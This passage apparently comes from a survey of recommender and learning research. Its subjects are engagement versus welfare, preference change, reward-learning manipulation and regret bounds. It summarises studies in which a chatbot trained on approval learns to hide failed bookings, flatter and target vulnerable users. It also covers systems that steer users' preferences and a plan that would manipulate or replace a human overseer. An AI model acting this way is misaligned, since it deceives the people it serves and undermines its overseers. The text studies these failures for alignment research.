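Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. They say the app had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that the reminders gave the app new evidence, which changed those users' feeds. After the campaign, the app did recommend more of the kinds of video that celebrity fans tend to watch, and users played a larger share of what it recommended. Live-stream viewing, which is outside the short-video recommender, didn't change.

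Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers estimate that people who saw a reminder because of the boost used the app 93 per cent more at night that week, which is a lot to attribute to one clip of less than 30 seconds. Celebrity videos' share of the feed was only 0.6 per cent higher than normal after the campaign, while the share of gaming videos was 3.9 per cent higher. If the explanation is right, the change should also be largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

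If the researchers are right, the app had been missing better matches, where "better" means only that people watch the videos more. Much of the extra viewing happened in the middle of the night, after a campaign meant to get people to go to bed. The researchers didn't measure whether users were better off, and they leave that question open.

### Users who are still learning their own tastes

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a user who tries several film genres before deciding that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are sincere, but they are a poor guide to her tastes because she is still learning what she likes.

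If the user is a no-regret learner, an observer who copies her previous choice can predict her best option almost as well as she does. When each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than hers. If she loses 12 units of value over her first 100 films while finding out what she likes, the observer loses at most 13.

The observer can't be sure of learning the rest of her tastes, though. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to her. A comedy might be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and once she watches only thrillers, her choices give no further evidence of which. A service that runs out of thrillers then has to guess what to offer next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can recover the full preferences of every no-regret user. A user whose choices stay somewhat random is easier to learn about. If she picks a genre more often the more she values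 it, and her estimates become accurate over time, an observer can work out how much she values each genre relative to the others.

The observer in this model has no influence on what she tries, but a recommender that copied her choices would also decide what she saw next. If it started copying her after three comedies, she might never try thrillers, even if her tastes stayed the same.

### Items that people react to more often

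People may comment on a political argument more readily than on a gardening film, regardless of which they enjoyed more. A learner's crudest mistake would be to treat silence as dislike. Suppose 90 per cent of viewers enjoy the gardening film but only 5 per cent rate it, while 60 per cent enjoy the argument and half rate it. If the ratings are honest and representative, 100 showings of each produce 4.5 positive ratings for the film and 30 for the argument. A learner that maximised positive ratings would settle on the argument.

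*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) shows that unequal feedback matters even for algorithms that avoid this mistake. It analyses no-regret algorithms that are designed to serve users' welfare but only sometimes receive feedback on the items they show. If people start reacting to an item more often, some of these algorithms show it more often, some less often, and others about as often as before.

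An item that people rarely rate can get more showings than one they rate often. Suppose a learner keeps showing each item until it has the 50 ratings it needs to rule out a bad one. A bad gardening film takes about 1,000 showings to rule out, and a bad argument about 100. If the learner instead gave every item a fixed trial of 1,000 showings, the two would get equal exposure. Frequent ratings can also increase an item's exposure. If the argument is the better item, the learner can identify it sooner and start showing it more often.

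These algorithms all have no regret, so a viewer's average loss from bad items goes to zero. But regret doesn't limit how unevenly an algorithm treats two items that are equally good for her. Two equally good cooks could end up with very different audiences because one has more talkative viewers, and the platform's choice of algorithm would determine which cook benefits.

### Creators who compete for engagement

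*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended. Each creator decides how much quality to put into an item and how many tricks, such as a misleading headline or a provocative tone. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort and make the item worse for the user. She refuses any item that would leave her worse off than watching nothing.

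In a simple version, an item's value to the user is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks, its engagement is its quality plus its tricks, and tricks are free. Suppose every creator starts with an item that has neither quality nor tricks, so it is worth 1. A creator who adds 0.5 of tricks wins every recommendation, although her item is worth only 0.5. A rival then adds 0.6, and the tricks keep increasing until the items are worth nothing to the user. After that, a creator can only get ahead by improving quality. If she raises it by 0.3, she can add another 0.3 of tricks without losing the user. The items with the highest quality therefore also contain the most tricks, and the user gains nothing from the extra quality.

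If the platform instead chose at random among the items users would accept, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, so they would make plain items, each worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever users are all alike and a plain item has positive value. If a plain item is worth nothing, users end up with nothing under either system.

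In this example, before the creators responded, items differed only in quality and engagement tracked welfare perfectly: items with more engagement were worth correspondingly more to the user. The learner then rewarded creators for finding items whose engagement did not match their value to the user. So whether engagement tracks welfare depends on both how users behave and what creators choose to make.

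The comparison with random recommendation is less clear when users differ in how well they tolerate tricks. In cases Immorlica and colleagues construct with two kinds of user, engagement ranking does better than random recommendation when the two kinds are fairly similar and worse when they are far apart.

The researchers also looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in the survey data from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, using favourites as a measure of quality and the author's anger as a measure of tricks. Angrier tweets had more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This support is weak because the correlations are small and favourites are a form of engagement, so people may press the button more often on angry tweets whatever their quality.

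### Why slow learning discourages effort

Content quality can fall even if the platform measures users' welfare perfectly and tricks are impossible. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, studies a platform whose payoff is the user's utility. Creators make a new item every round and care about how often the platform recommends them.

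The platform uses a version of Hedge or EXP3, two standard no-regret algorithms. Hedge keeps a running total of how well each creator's items would have served users, and recommends creators with higher totals more often. EXP3 does the same but estimates the totals from the items it showed. The *learning rate* sets how strongly the totals affect recommendations. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the round, so the algorithm doesn't overreact to a few results.

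A low learning rate also means that one good video barely changes how often the platform recommends its creator. Suppose a video of quality $p$ costs its creator $p^2$ to make, and each recommendation is worth 1 to her. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round, so all later rounds together are worth 9 times the present one. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the video raises her chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most $\eta p$. It therefore earns her at most $9\eta p$, and she won't make it if it costs more than that:

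$$p^2 \le 9\eta p \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 9\eta$$

| Round | Learning rate | Highest quality worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

In this model, users can't get more from a video than the effort that went into it, so their welfare also approaches zero. Hu and colleagues' upper bound for EXP3 is looser but shrinks towards zero as well.

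Raising the learning rate is not a straightforward fix, because creators' behaviour may then no longer settle into a simple equilibrium. Haghtalab and colleagues propose waiting longer before using feedback when users try to mislead the learner, but that doesn't help here because it postpones the reward for good work.

### Dropping creators who fall below a standard

Hu and colleagues' first remedy keeps Hedge but permanently stops recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. Suppose there are ten equally good creators, with the same costs and discounting as before, and the platform sets the threshold just under 0.3. Meeting it costs a creator just under 0.09 and preserves her one-in-ten chance of being recommended next round, which is worth 0.09 to her today. She therefore meets the threshold in every round except the last, when there are no future recommendations to lose.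 If the threshold were higher, she would do better to make no effort and accept removal.

The threshold is low because ten creators share one audience. If a single creator served the whole audience, she would have ten times as much to lose and would accept a threshold of up to about 0.95. In this model, users can get better content when creators compete less directly.

The researchers' more sophisticated algorithm uses this fact for users with different tastes. It gives each creator a separate standard, which can be tailored to one group of users, and drops her if she falls short of it for any user. It then recommends the creator whose standard suits the user best. The guarantee on users' welfare no longer shrinks as the number of creators grows. Users do as well as they could under any algorithm in a limiting case, where there are at least as many creators as kinds of user and costs stay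 negligible until quality nears a ceiling.

These guarantees assume that the platform observes the quality of every creator's item, including items it showed to nobody. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a similar method would work for a platform that learns only from responses to what it recommends. Permanent removal would be risky there, because individual responses are noisy. If such a platform misjudged one good video in ten, it would drop more than half of its conscientious creators by their seventh video.

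## Whether the algorithm changes the users it learns from

Creators adapt to the algorithm, and users may change too, even without thinking about it. Suppose a viewer with no special interest in woodworking sees a week of woodworking lessons. By the end she knows the presenters and the tools, and the next lesson appeals to her more than the first one did. The algorithm's recommendations have made its earlier estimate of her wrong. The case for learning from myopic users assumed that such estimates stay accurate from one month to the next.

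It is hard to tell from field data whether an algorithm has changed its users' tastes. Luo and colleagues think the bedtime reminders revealed a taste that viewers already had, but an app's records would look much the same if viewers had acquired the taste while using it.

### Tastes that depend on past choices

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user whose tastes depend on what she has already chosen. In each round, the learner shows her a menu of items and she picks one. Her *memory* is the share of her past choices that went to each item. It gives every item a score, and she picks from the menu with probabilities proportional to the scores. If $v$ is her memory, $f_i(v)$ is the score of item $i$ and $K$ is the menu, then

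$$P(\text{she picks } i) = \frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} f_j(v)}$$

Suppose there are 20 kinds of video, each menu offers two of them, and a viewer's score for each kind is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of her memory. She has watched every kind equally, so she has no preference between any two. The learner then puts woodworking in every menu, next to a random alternative. At first she picks it half the time. This raises its score, so she picks it more often, until it makes up about 80 per cent of her memory. Its score is then 0.84, each alternative scores about 0.21, and she picks woodworking four times out of five.

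If the learner had put gossip in every menu, she would have become just as keen on gossip. She always clicks on what she wants, but what she comes to want depends on which kind of item the learner showed her.

### Benchmarks that no learner can match

With users like this, no learner can match some natural benchmarks. Suppose the platform earns the same from all 20 kinds of video for 5,000 rounds. Then advertisers start paying for only one kind, and nobody could have predicted which. If it is woodworking, a platform that had put woodworking in every menu from the start would get about 4,000 paid plays in the next 5,000 rounds. A platform that had kept the user's viewing spread evenly across the kinds, and promoted woodworking as soon as advertisers started paying for it, would get about 3,000, because the user's memory shifts slowly. Doubling the length of both periods would double the gap.

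Agarwal and Brown prove that a learner can't always avoid such losses. In some cases, its average regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus never goes to zero, even if it has an exact model of how the user's tastes respond. The same is true against the best mix of choices it could get from a user with an even history. Repeating that mix changes her memory, which may leave the learner with worse options.

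A learner can match the best mix of choices that it could bring about in any round, whatever the viewer has watched before. In the example, the hardest viewer to interest in woodworking has watched none of it and equal amounts of everything else. If woodworking is in every menu, she picks it 45 per cent of the time. The best such mix, which serves as the benchmark, therefore can't contain more than 45 per cent woodworking, although a platform that kept offering it would raise that share to 80 per cent. Under certain conditions, Agarwal and Brown's algorithm has regret against this benchmark that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, average regret is about 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.03 over a million.

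The algorithm first estimates how her tastes respond to her past choices by steering her to histories close to an even mix of the kinds of video. It has to extrapolate from these to other histories because her memory counts all past choices equally, so each large shift takes longer than the one before. Suppose it had to observe her after 40 histories, any two of which differ by at least 50 percentage points in the share of some kind of video. This would take more than 7 million rounds, even if it controlled every choice she made.

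If she is always willing enough to try unfamiliar items, the benchmark comes close to including every sufficiently varied mix. Agarwal and Brown argue from this for varied recommendations, since a platform that never lets a user narrow her viewing too far can still change course. But all these results concern the platform's reward, and none measures whether she is better off as a woodworking enthusiast.

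### When memory fades

In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) give older choices less weight in a user's memory. Suppose gossip makes up 80 per cent of a viewer's memory after 10,000 choices. If all choices count equally, she must make 6,000 choices of other kinds to bring gossip down to half. If each choice instead loses 1 per cent of its weight every time she makes another, roughly the last 100 choices dominate, and she needs only 47 choices of other kinds.

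A user's forgetting can let the learner match many more benchmarks. If items become more appealing roughly in proportion to their familiarity, and the user's memory is long but much shorter than the whole interaction, the learner can match nearly any mix of choices, including very one-sided ones. This gives the platform a better guarantee, but it also means that the learner can lead the user to almost whichever mix yields the highest reward.

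If her memory covers only a fixed number of recent choices, the learner can still do this as long as payoffs don't change too often. But the result depends on how familiarity affects taste. If that relationship can take any smooth form, the loss for a user with a short memory can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of items, even against the modest benchmark of mixes that are always available and with payoffs that never change.

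### How far ahead the learner looks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed him some. The first is worth −100 to him, and each one after that is worth 100 because his preferences have changed. A system that counts only his next response won't show him any. Over two steps, a system would break even by showing them to him, and over three or more it would gain.

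The learner faces the same calculation as Shirali's listener, who gave up a song she half enjoyed to get a better feed. If changing the user costs the learner $C$ now and gains it $g$ on every later item, the change is worthwhile when the learner's effective horizon is longer than

$$1 + \frac{C}{g}$$

For Bob, the learner has an incentive to make the change once it plans over 2 steps. If the change reduced viewing by 5 minutes at first and then added a tenth of a minute per later item, the learner would have to plan over 51 steps, and a viewer of short clips might watch that many in an evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for users with two possible sets of preferences. If the learner can get a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, it has an incentive to make the change once it plans far enough ahead.

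This seems to favour learners that look only one step ahead. Such a learner gains nothing from changing the user, but it can change her by accident. If woodworking earned slightly more per play than anything else, a one-step learner would put it in every menu, and the viewer in the earlier example would still end up watching it about 80 per cent of the time.

Some harmful influence also increases engagement only over a short horizon. Suppose a trusting reader spends 6 minutes on a clickbait article and 5 on an honest one. After one clickbait article, she trusts the site less and spends only 3 minutes on clickbait and 2 on an honest article. A one-step learner chooses clickbait every time and gets 3 minutes per article after the first, whereas honest articles would have kept getting 5. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

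### Whose preferences the learner should serve

Defining welfare by a person's own considered judgement works only if that judgement stays the same, and Bob's changes when he comes to believe conspiracy theories. Beforehand, he would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but afterwards he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for a system to serve someone whose preferences can change, and find a problem with each.

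The system could stick to Bob's *initial* preferences. It would then leave him alone, but a therapy chatbot that followed the same rule would encourage a client's unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the start, even if he was bound to question them later. A system that serves initial preferences can also still change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

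A recommender that maximises total clicks over time converts Bob, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. This happens even though the recommender roughly follows the more respectful-sounding approach of serving his *current* preferences at each moment, since each click comes from Bob as he is when he makes it.

People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to go by their *final* preferences. But a system scored only on those preferences has even more incentive to change them, and it would convert Bob even if it looked just one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this objective, because people rate answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them.

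The remaining familiar option is to serve the preferences the user would endorse, for instance if he had full information and made no mistakes in reasoning. Somebody then has to decide which preferences those are. Even if they decide correctly, serving those preferences can change the user so that he no longer holds them, as happened with the poet's ambition.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may influence someone only if each of that person's possible selves would be at least as well off as without the system. For Bob, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. They don't think the numbers alone can settle which objective is right, because the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence is welcome. For example, Bob might dislike difficult music until he has heard enough of it.

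Philosophers have raised similar doubts about recommenders. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for the worst case, in which a system gradually replaces a user's wishes with ones that suit its own objectives and then appears to serve her by satisfying them.

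### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

A system that doesn't know what someone wants can ask, but it may be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines conditions meant to prevent that influence. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker is easier to achieve and would earn the child a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the goal of becoming a doctor.

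- Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and the child knows this. The child asks the mother. The process is *riggable*, because the child can choose the answer.
- Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is *unriggable*.
- Suppose the parents always agree. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.

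More exactly, let $\pi$ be the system's course of action, $h$ a possible history of events and $R$ a goal it might learn, written as a reward function. A process is unriggable if the average goal it leads to,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every $\pi$, at the start and from any later point. With a riggable process, a system may even choose an action that is certain to leave it worse off by every goal it is considering, because the action pushes it towards an easier goal.

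Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a program that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals for white and black, so that it has to make its own side lose. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of ending up with the goal "white wins", so the process is unriggable. The program still swaps, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

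A feed that shows someone gossip for a week and then asks whether she wants more is riggable, meaning that it can steer the answer it learns from. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy would be to estimate what she would have said if asked at the start. That makes the process uninfluenceable, because nothing the feed shows her can change that answer. But it also ties the feed to her initial preferences, so the objection about the therapy client applies again.

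These conditions protect only the way the system learns its goal. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language summary of the paper, pointed out that a system with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile has no goal-learning process to rig, but could still give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, a recommender with the fixed goal of maximising viewing time can increase that time by turning the viewer into someone who watches more.

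### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when training rewards it for users' approval. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. The model held conversations in four settings: therapy-style support, bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. These covered 28 narrower scenarios and 128,000 opening prompts.

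Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, conceal failed bookings, play down the risks of bad decisions and agree with extreme political views. In the advice setting, it also changed what the simulated users did. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and then gave higher ratings, so the model learned to push users towards that step. The researchers built this pattern into the simulation and call it unrealistic. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same general tendency.

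At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most therapy users respond sensibly and left as few as 2 per cent vulnerable. The model learned to behave badly only with the vulnerable users.

Harmful encouragement can raise a model's average rating even if few users are vulnerable, as long as the model can tell who they are. Suppose this encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 5. A model that treats everybody alike gains from it only if more than five-eighths of users are vulnerable. A model that can identify the vulnerable users can encourage only them, so its average rating rises however few there are.

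A model can learn to identify vulnerable users by a trait that has nothing to do with vulnerability. In one version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another, both groups' opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify the vulnerable users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

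The safeguards helped only partly. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little after training, and they did not change for the therapy model that targeted 2 per cent of users.

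Williams and colleagues had no real users, so their results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiments therefore mostly show a model exploiting weaknesses that users already had, which doesn't require a long horizon, and provide less evidence about lasting changes in what people want. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is closer to a real case, although it included several changes besides the use of user ratings.

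Later work suggests that training on approval is only part of the explanation for flattery. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of open models through 741 stages of training and measured how readily each model changed its verdict on a moral question to suit the user. Most did so even before the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and their average tendency could rise or fall at different stages. But that later training, especially the stage that uses preferences between answers, mostly determined which questions a released model yielded on. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) found that training for warmth can also produce flattery, without any reward for approval.

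Researchers have also begun to measure manipulation of real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

Whether a chatbot's flattery leads to lasting manipulation is still an open question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how it might happen to someone who keeps discussing a personal conflict with a chatbot. Agreeable replies bring her back, she reveals more each time, and the system could eventually use that information to narrow her choices. The paper offers this as a mechanism to test, because the studies it cites don't establish the whole sequence.

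## What a regret bound proves about alignment

Tests for manipulation can only examine systems that already exist. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, would also like a proof that a system will serve its users before anyone relies on it. They often look for this proof in a *regret bound*, a proven limit on how large a learner's regret can get. But a learner can satisfy an excellent regret bound and still serve its users badly. Whether the bound ensures good service depends on what the regret counts, which alternative it is measured against, and whether the learner can recover from its mistakes.

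### Why alignment researchers use regret

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares two kinds of guarantee. A *batch* guarantee covers new cases that come from the same distribution as the training data. Such a guarantee for a recommender trained on last year's viewing no longer applies once there are new videos or viewers have new interests. Christiano considers batch guarantees more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings.

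Under an *online* guarantee, the system's total score on any sequence of cases is close to that of the best fixed method in some comparison class. The gap between the two scores is called the regret. The total includes every mistake the system makes while learning. The comparison class could contain every strategy a person could carry out, which gives "human-level" an exact meaning. In the related post *Problem*, Christiano uses the size of the regret to measure how much training a system needs to reach that level.

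A system needs much more training if it can judge a method only by trying it. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate methods. A weather forecaster can check each evening what every method would have predicted, so its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of methods, which is about 7 here, ignoring constants. A recommender sees responses only to the items it showed, so it may have to try all the methods in turn, and its regret can then be closer to 1,000.

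### When an answer changes how people score it

An online guarantee becomes ambiguous if the system's output can affect the feedback. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question plainly or with flattery, and reading a flattering answer changes the user's standards for scoring answers.

| | Score by her standards after a plain answer | Score by her standards after a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 4 |
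| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 |

On one of Christiano's two readings, the guarantee takes as given whatever standards the user ends up with. A chatbot that answers plainly and one that flatters can then both have zero regret. The user scores the plain answer 7 and would have scored flattery 5, but if the chatbot flatters her, her standards change and a plain answer would have scored only 4.

On his other reading, the guarantee takes as given how each answer would change her standards. A plain answer then scores 7 and a flattering one scores 9, so a chatbot that answers plainly has a regret of 2.

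So the second reading rewards manipulation, while the first only permits it. Christiano says guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI. A company with such a guarantee would still need to check whether its chatbot had settled on plain answers or on flattery.

In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano describes a system that relies on the first kind of guarantee. Its payoff is a score between −1 and 1 from a human overseer called Hugh. Hugh scores only a small random share of the answers, so he can examine each of these thoroughly. He can ask the same system for help with any questions that come up, and he can wait to see how a plan turns out before scoring it.

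Waiting gives Hugh better evidence but also gives the plan more time to affect him. The plan with the highest eventual score might be one that replaces him with a more agreeable rater. Christiano suggests having a second AI system help Hugh check for such manipulation early. He also suggests giving honest work nearly the maximum score and giving any manipulation Hugh detects a very low one. If honest work scores 0.9, successful manipulation scores 1 and detected manipulation scores −1, then manipulation raises the expected score only if it succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time.

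### What the regret counts

A regret bound covers only the payoff in its formula. In the music example, a learner that always plays the singer has zero engagement regret, because the worker would have listened to calm music for less time. She still loses 0.2 of welfare per item, or 200 over 1,000 items. The bound on engagement regret limits her loss only if the mismatch between engagement and welfare is also limited, as in the optimistic argument.

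The payoff in a regret bound can also belong to someone other than the user. In the repeated pricing example, the seller had very little regret because it took almost all of the myopic buyer's surplus.

Even when the payoff is the right one, its total can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and the benchmark is a competent person. The chatbot does better by 0.01 on each of 9,990 trivial questions and worse by 1 on each of ten medical ones. It finishes about 90 ahead of the person, so it has no regret, even though it got all ten medical questions wrong. Christiano himself raises this objection, imagining a predictor that gains a "point" whenever it predicts some trivial detail better than a human could, then uses those points to offset wrong predictions when the stakes are high.

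Christiano's remedy, which he calls unsatisfying, is to compare the system with simple modifications of itself. For example, a person could use the chatbot for trivial questions and rely on her own judgement for medical ones. That combination would score 10 more than the chatbot alone, so by this comparison the chatbot has a regret of 10. But over 10,000 questions this is only 0.001 per question, and a bound that allowed a total regret of 100 wouldn't rule out this failure.

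### Policy regret

The usual definition of regret also works poorly when items affect later payoffs. Suppose item x has a payoff of 0.6 now but lowers every payoff in the next round by 0.3, as a misleading headline might by making the reader less trusting for a while. Item y has a payoff of 0.5 and doesn't affect later payoffs.

| | First round | Each later round | Total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
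| Always show x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 300.3 |
| Always show y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

Ordinary regret compares the payoff from x with the payoff y would have given in the same round, after the previous x had lowered the payoffs. In that round, y would have given 0.2, less than the 0.3 from x. A learner that always shows x therefore has no ordinary regret, although its total payoff is about 200 lower than it would have been with y.

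A learner that always shows y has an ordinary regret of 0.1 per round, because showing x in any given round would have brought a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5. To have no regret in the ordinary sense, the learner must stop showing y in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Its reward then falls towards 0.3 per round, so low ordinary regret guarantees a bad result in this example.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that the ordinary benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the other side reacts to the items the learner showed but the learner collects the payoffs of different ones. They add that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by finding an action that gives every option low payoffs afterwards, because the alternatives it is compared with would then do badly too.

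They propose measuring policy regret instead. If $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ is the payoff in round $t$ after the learner has shown items $a_1$ to $a_t$, then policy regret against the best single item is

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned if it had shown item $a$ from the start and the other side had reacted to that. For a learner that always shows x, policy regret over 1,000 rounds is 500 − 300.3 = 199.7.

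A learner can keep policy regret low if the other side remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner shows the same item for a whole block of rounds and treats the block's average payoff as a single result. With blocks of ten rounds, x averages at most 0.33 and y at least 0.47, so the learner can now identify y as the better item. But it gets fewer results to learn from, and its policy regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

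The blocks have to be longer than the other side's memory. In the digital addiction experiment, the drop in people's use was still fading weeks after the payments stopped. To allow for a habit like that, a company would have to run each version of its ranking algorithm for months before judging it, as in a long holdout experiment.

If the user's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose a user will leave for good if the first item she sees is the wrong one of two, and the learner can't tell which that is. Any method will pick one of the two at least half the time, and if that item is the wrong one, the learner will lose her at least half the time. Once she has left, no item would earn anything, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero even though it lost her.

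The two measures can conflict in cases other than items x and y. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some settings every sequence of choices that does well on one measure does badly on the other. It also proves that the conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret algorithms that barely react to any few recent rounds. This could describe a user who adjusts slowly to a feed. But the measure in this result only covers what would have happened if the learner had acted differently in a limited number of recent rounds, well under 1,000 in a game of a million, so it would miss a change in the user that built up over a longer period. Newer work such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes an opponent with a limited memory.

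Policy regret isn't always the better measure for the user, either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the first conspiracy theory Bob sees is worth −100 and each later one is worth 100. A system that never shows him any has no ordinary regret, because the next one would always be worth −100. Over ten items, though, its policy regret is 800, because showing him only conspiracy theories would have yielded −100 once and 100 nine times. Policy regret exposes damage that ordinary regret misses if the payoff measures welfare by a fixed standard, but if the payoff is whatever the user responds to at the time, a learner with low policy regret has to change the user whenever doing so raises the total payoff.

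### Mistakes that the learner can't undo

A low average regret is reassuring only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a learner shows a risky item in 100 of 10,000 rounds, and each showing has a 5 per cent chance of irreparably harming the user. If each harm counts as a loss of 1, these showings add 5 to the learner's expected regret, or 0.0005 per round. But the user's chance of escaping all harm is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

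Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score a learner by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, which gives its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They also require the total gap between the learner's score and the benchmark's to go to zero as the number of rounds grows, which is stricter than requiring a low average gap.

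A learner can't achieve this by trial and error, because any action it hasn't tried might be wonderful or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. They assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in general a learner must either ask constantly or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

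The result is better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The learner can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. Over longer periods, it avoids catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does and asks for help in a smaller share of rounds.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to learners that also have to earn a high reward. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, another to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which.

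Some researchers get round this problem by comparing the learner with a reference policy only in the situations the learner reaches. A learner that has landed in Hell then counts as a success, because no action would do better there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. Under their assumptions, the learner's average regret against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help still both go to zero.

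Both can go to zero very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the upper limit on the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With one number, the learner might ask in 10 per cent of 10,000 rounds. With ten numbers, it might ask in 66 per cent of them, and the limit wouldn't fall to 10 per cent until after $10^{22}$ rounds. These are worst-case figures that ignore constants, so a real system might ask far less often, but describing somebody's evening would take many more than ten numbers.

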